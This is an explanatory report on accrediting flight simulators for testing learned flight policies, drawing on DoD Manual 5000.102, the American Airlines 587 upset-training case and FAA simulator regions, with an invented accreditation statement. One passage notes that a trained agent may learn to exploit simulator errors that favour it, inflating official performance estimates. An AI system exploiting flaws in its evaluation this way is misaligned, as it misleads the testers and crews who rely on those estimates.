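On-policy data can be enough when the responses to tried and untried actions depend on the same unknown quantity. If an aircraft is heavier than the simulator assumes, it will respond differently to both pulls and pushes, so flights with pulls can reveal the extra weight and correct the prediction for pushes. But an error in the aerodynamic table at negative angles of attack affects only pushes, so flights with only pulls would not reveal it. Parikh and colleagues prove a version of this for a system with K possible conditions whose effects are known. The data determine the mix of conditions if and only if the responses to the tried actions, together with the fact that the conditions' shares add up to one, give K independent equations.

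Otherwise somebody has to try the other action. If nothing has changed and that action is worse, each trial loses at least some amount p. Parikh and colleagues prove that a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a hidden change must lose at least 0.75p on average when there is no change. Noisy results may require more trials.

In their simulated fleet of 999 vending machines, small randomized tests were worth the cost when mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines. When the shift in the corner zones was entirely hidden from the sales data, tests raised profit by a median of 72 percent over the original policy, compared with 51 percent for recalibration from current results. When nothing had changed, the tests reduced profit by about 2 percent in most cases. Two methods that explored on all machines without a budget also lost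 profit in that case, one by 16 to 30 percent and the other by 87 to 96 percent. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy gained more than a few percent.

The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating each test's downside, but the tests it ranked as most valuable did no better than randomly chosen ones. A flight team could similarly use its simulator to estimate the downside of a few deliberate pushes before flying them. Those estimates depend on the simulator's predictions for the pushes, which are themselves in doubt, so the first pushes should be gentle and at a safe altitude.

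## Writing the policy's region into an accreditation decision

Someone has to decide whether the evidence about a simulator is good enough for an official test. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoD Manual 5000.102, sets the rules for this decision in US operational testing, which checks whether a weapon works in realistic conditions before troops depend on it.

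The manual applies when simulated results replace live data that a test would otherwise need. It therefore covers a simulator that estimates how often an agent survives a missile, but not one that developers use only to train the agent. Some teams may want to use one simulator for both. Training may then have taught the agent to exploit simulator errors that favour it, so the official estimate would be too high. The manual has no rule against sharing a simulator in this way. Its closest rule forbids engineers from validating a simulation with data that they used to create, fit or train it.

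### What the manual requires

The agency that runs the operational test also accredits the simulator. It can do so only after engineers have validated the simulator for the intended evaluation in the intended "domain or region of the operational envelope". The envelope is roughly the range of conditions in which forces expect to use the system.

In the validation plan, engineers list the factors they will vary and describe any others that could significantly affect the results. They also have to state how much of the envelope the live data will cover and, where possible, how they will validate the rest.

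Testers should collect live data so as to minimize extrapolation. Where they have none, they can use sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed model or expert review, but they have to present the simulated results there with their limitations. They may also extrapolate from well-established physical laws if they quantify the uncertainty. Missing live data may sometimes prevent accreditation, but the manual sets no threshold, so the test agency has to use its judgement.

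These rules appear to be current. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, includes changes up to July 2026 but none to this manual. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists an April 2026 change to the department's instruction on acquisition routes, which is a separate document.

### Room for a policy's region

A planner could write a policy's region into these documents without changing the rules. The statement of intended use could name the policy's version. The factors could include angle of attack, sideslip and the size of the commands as well as the starting conditions. The coverage figures could give more weight to states where the policy spends more time. The test agency has to check whether an earlier validation applies to a new use, so if the intended use named the policy's version, retraining would trigger that check.

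The manual does not require any of this. The planner chooses the factors, and the version control plan covers the simulator but not the agent flying in it. The manual calls for live data "spanning as much of the operational space as possible" and suggests space-filling designs, which don't depend on the policy. The Department of Defense guidebook that accompanies the manual does not prescribe any method.

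A team could therefore fly every planned combination of starting conditions and report complete coverage, even if the policy spends much of its time in states with little data. A reviewer could object that the plan leaves out an important condition, but would first have to know that the policy reaches it. This manual does not require the team to run the policy to find out which states it visits.

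### Airline pilots beyond the data

Airlines had a similar problem with human pilots, who also carry habits from a simulator into an aircraft. In the 1990s, some airlines began *upset training*, in which pilots practise recovering from extreme attitudes. They used simulators that engineers had checked mainly in normal flight. In one exercise, the pilot pulls back until the stall warning sounds and then eases off. Foster and colleagues describe a common error in which the angle of attack rises past the range where the simulator is accurate. They warn that pilots could learn the wrong response, which trainers call *negative training*.

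The best-documented case is American Airlines' training programme. One exercise imitated the wake of a large jet, according to the *Aircraft Accident Report* by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents. The simulator rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. Meanwhile, it disabled the ailerons, spoilers and rudder until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed, then restored them over 1.3 seconds. A pilot who pushed a rudder pedal early in the roll would have seen no effect.

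In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 flew into wake turbulence after taking off from New York. The first officer, who had been through this training, made a series of large, alternating rudder inputs. The resulting loads broke off the tail fin, and 265 people died. The NTSB's letter to the regulator, *Safety Recommendation* (2004), criticised the exercise for encouraging rudder use without showing the sideslip and side loads that would build up in a real aircraft.

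Airbus's chief test pilot had discussed the limits of simulators with the airline in 1997, and wrote to colleagues that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles". The airline's manager of simulation engineering replied after the accident that staff had monitored sideslip and angle of attack while developing the exercises, and that the manoeuvres stayed within the range of valid data. Even if that was true when the developers flew the exercises, trainees chose their own pedal inputs and could have reached other angles.

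The accident is therefore only partial evidence that leaving the validated region is dangerous. The disabled controls would have been misleading at any angle of attack, because the error was in the response to a command. The NTSB's *AA587 findings* (2022) state only that the exercise "could have" led the first officer to control strategies that would produce a very different response in flight. The board named the rudder inputs as the main cause, and the design of the rudder system and parts of the training as contributing factors.

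### An envelope that the instructor can see

Congress later made upset training compulsory for US airlines, and the FAA concluded that many existing simulators might not be accurate enough for it. Since March 2019, airlines have been able to use a simulator for this training only if the FAA has qualified it for the purpose. The FAA defines three regions that together cover every combination of angle of attack and sideslip a simulator can reach.

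| Region | Source of the aerodynamic model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-validated | Engineers have matched the model to flight-test data | High |
| Wind tunnel or analytical | Wind tunnel tests or other reliable predictions, without a comparison with flight | Moderate |
| Extrapolated | Values carried beyond the other two regions, for example by holding the last one | Low (a "best guess") |

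The simulator's operator has to declare where the data for these regions came from. A qualified pilot then flies each upset exercise, including at least one with the nose high, one with the nose low and one at a steep bank. The recovery should stay out of the extrapolated region, apart from brief excursions.

During training, the instructor's screen shows when the aircraft leaves the validated regions. It also shows the pilot's control inputs and how close the aircraft is to its limits on speed, load factor and angle of attack. This additional information matters because a plot of angle of attack and sideslip alone would not have revealed the fault in American's exercise. The FAA's *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) advises that simulators generally shouldn't weaken the controls to cause an upset. It also says that the boundary between valid and invalid may be unclear.

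Declaring an envelope is harder for an old simulator. Viitanen (2017), in *Estimating the Validated Training Envelope of Simulators*, did this for a Super King Air 300 turboprop simulator that its manufacturer no longer supported. Viitanen had to read the source code to find the range of the aerodynamic data, then test the simulator's response against the available flight-test data. A team building a simulator for a learned policy could avoid this work by recording the source of every table entry from the start.

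With that record, the simulator could look up the region at every step, much as it looks up the lift. No instructor can watch billions of simulated missions, so software would have to count the time a policy spends in each region and sort that time by command.

### A statement for one policy

The test agency could put these counts, together with the results of live tests, into a short statement. Here is an invented example for a missile-evasion policy:

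> The test agency accredits version 4.1 of the simulator for predicting how much height an F-16 loses when version 7.2 of the policy evades one missile. For this use, the average error must not exceed 150 feet in any kind of flight. In 10,000 simulated engagements, the policy spent 3 percent of its time at negative load factors, where there are no flight data. It spent 70 percent of the remaining time in gentle flight, 25 percent in hard turns and 5 percent near the stall. Engineers checked the simulator against 40 live test points from 12 flights, which they had not used to build or tune it. The largest density ratio is 2.5, in gentle flight. The real aircraft lost more height than the simulator predicted, by an average of 10 feet in gentle flight (11 points, standard error 15 feet), 40 feet in hard turns (16 points, standard error 50 feet) and 600 feet near the stall (13 points, standard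 error 220 feet). The accreditation therefore covers gentle flight and hard turns with the commands that the policy gave in these tests, and excludes flight near the stall and at negative load factors. The policy entered an excluded state in 20 percent of the simulated engagements. The accreditation lapses if anyone retrains the policy or changes the simulator, the missile model, the flight control software or the weapons the aircraft carries. It also lapses if the policy spends more than 10 percent of its time in excluded states over any ten later flights.

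The errors have to appear separately because their average, weighted by the policy's time, is only 47 feet, which is well within the limit.

If a simulated engagement passes near the stall for two seconds, the rest of it may be wrong, including the result. So although the policy spends only about 8 percent of its time in excluded states, 20 percent of the simulated results are unreliable. The agency can't drop these and report the average of the others, because the engagements that push an aircraft to its limits are probably the most dangerous. It needs live tests or a corrected simulator for those.

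The policy's version matters for a similar reason. Suppose developers retrain the policy, and the new version, 7.3, spends 55 percent of its time in gentle flight, 20 percent in hard turns and 25 percent near the stall. If the error in each kind of flight stays the same, the average error rises from 47 feet to 164, even though the simulator hasn't changed. The agency can calculate the new average from the old flights before anyone flies version 7.3. The calculation may be wrong if version 7.3 also uses different commands near the stall.

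### Three approaches to accreditation

A test agency could accredit the simulator once for the whole envelope, accredit it separately for each policy, or rely mainly on live tests and require less of the simulator.

The case for a single accreditation is that it does not depend on the policy, so developers can retrain as often as they like. Similarly, thousands of airline pilots with different habits train in the same simulator, and the FAA does not requalify it for each of them. A single accreditation also suits a simulator that several programmes share.

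It works for airlines partly because instructors choose the exercises and can stop a pilot who leaves the envelope. A policy in training has no such supervision unless its developers build it in. The data would also be very expensive. Two test points for each of the 15,625 combinations of states and commands in the earlier example would require 31,250 points, compared with 40 in the statement above. One flight can cover many combinations, and engineers can use physical laws to fill some gaps, but the most dangerous combinations are also the hardest to fly.

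Accrediting the simulator for each policy directs validation flights to the states that policy visits, but it is hard to keep up with updates. Lockheed Martin's engineers could send new software to the X-62A within hours. For programmes that the Pentagon's operational test office oversees, the manual requires the final validation plan at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the official simulation runs. A team that retrained its policy every day would produce 30 newer versions in that time.

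More reviews would also further strain a test office that is already losing staff. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress. It found that in February 2026 the test office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route to the field. The armed services' own test agencies accredit simulators, so the other programmes could still have policy-specific statements, but the test office would not normally review them.

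Advocates of live testing can argue that the real aircraft's performance matters most, so errors in the simulator used to train a policy matter little once the policy has done well in enough real flights. Live testing avoids arguments about coverage and is the most convincing approach for common situations that crews can fly safely.

It is much weaker for rare failures. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 percent of engagements takes 299 flights without a failure, and strictly, the count restarts after retraining. Live tests may also depend on simulation. Have Remy used a real aircraft but simulated missiles, so a wrong missile model could have made a poor manoeuvre look successful. The manual allows simulation partly because testers may lack realistic threats and some live tests would be unsafe.

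Secrecy affects all three approaches, but a policy-specific statement would be especially sensitive. An enemy who read the example above would learn how the aircraft evades missiles and where its developers' predictions are poor. The manual requires agencies to protect reports that reveal a weakness or advantage an adversary could exploit. Cleared reviewers could still use a detailed statement, and the government could publish a shorter version giving only the share of the policy's time that the accreditation covers.

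Even that seems unlikely for now. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports and that it defends cuts to the test office as saving money. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived earlier reports and oversight lists because, it says, the department had made them much harder for the public to find.

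### A standing region with a check for each version

As a compromise based on the airline precedent, the test agency could accredit the simulator once for a declared region of states and commands, smaller than the whole envelope, and then check each new policy against that region. Developers would run the new policy in the frozen simulator and count how often it left the region. This check would take hours of computing and require no flights.

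If the policy stayed inside the region and its density ratios remained low, a few paired flights could confirm that the real aircraft stayed inside too. If the policy left the region, the developers could fly new test points where it went, retrain it to stay inside, or add a limiter to block the commands that took it outside. The agency would have to agree on the thresholds in advance, because a team with a deadline will be tempted to dismiss excursions as too brief to matter.

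Most updates would then need only a short review, and the expensive flights would go to policies that did something new. The savings would be smallest for policies that have to fly near the aircraft's limits, as in missile evasion, because each new version might find another manoeuvre that nobody has tested.
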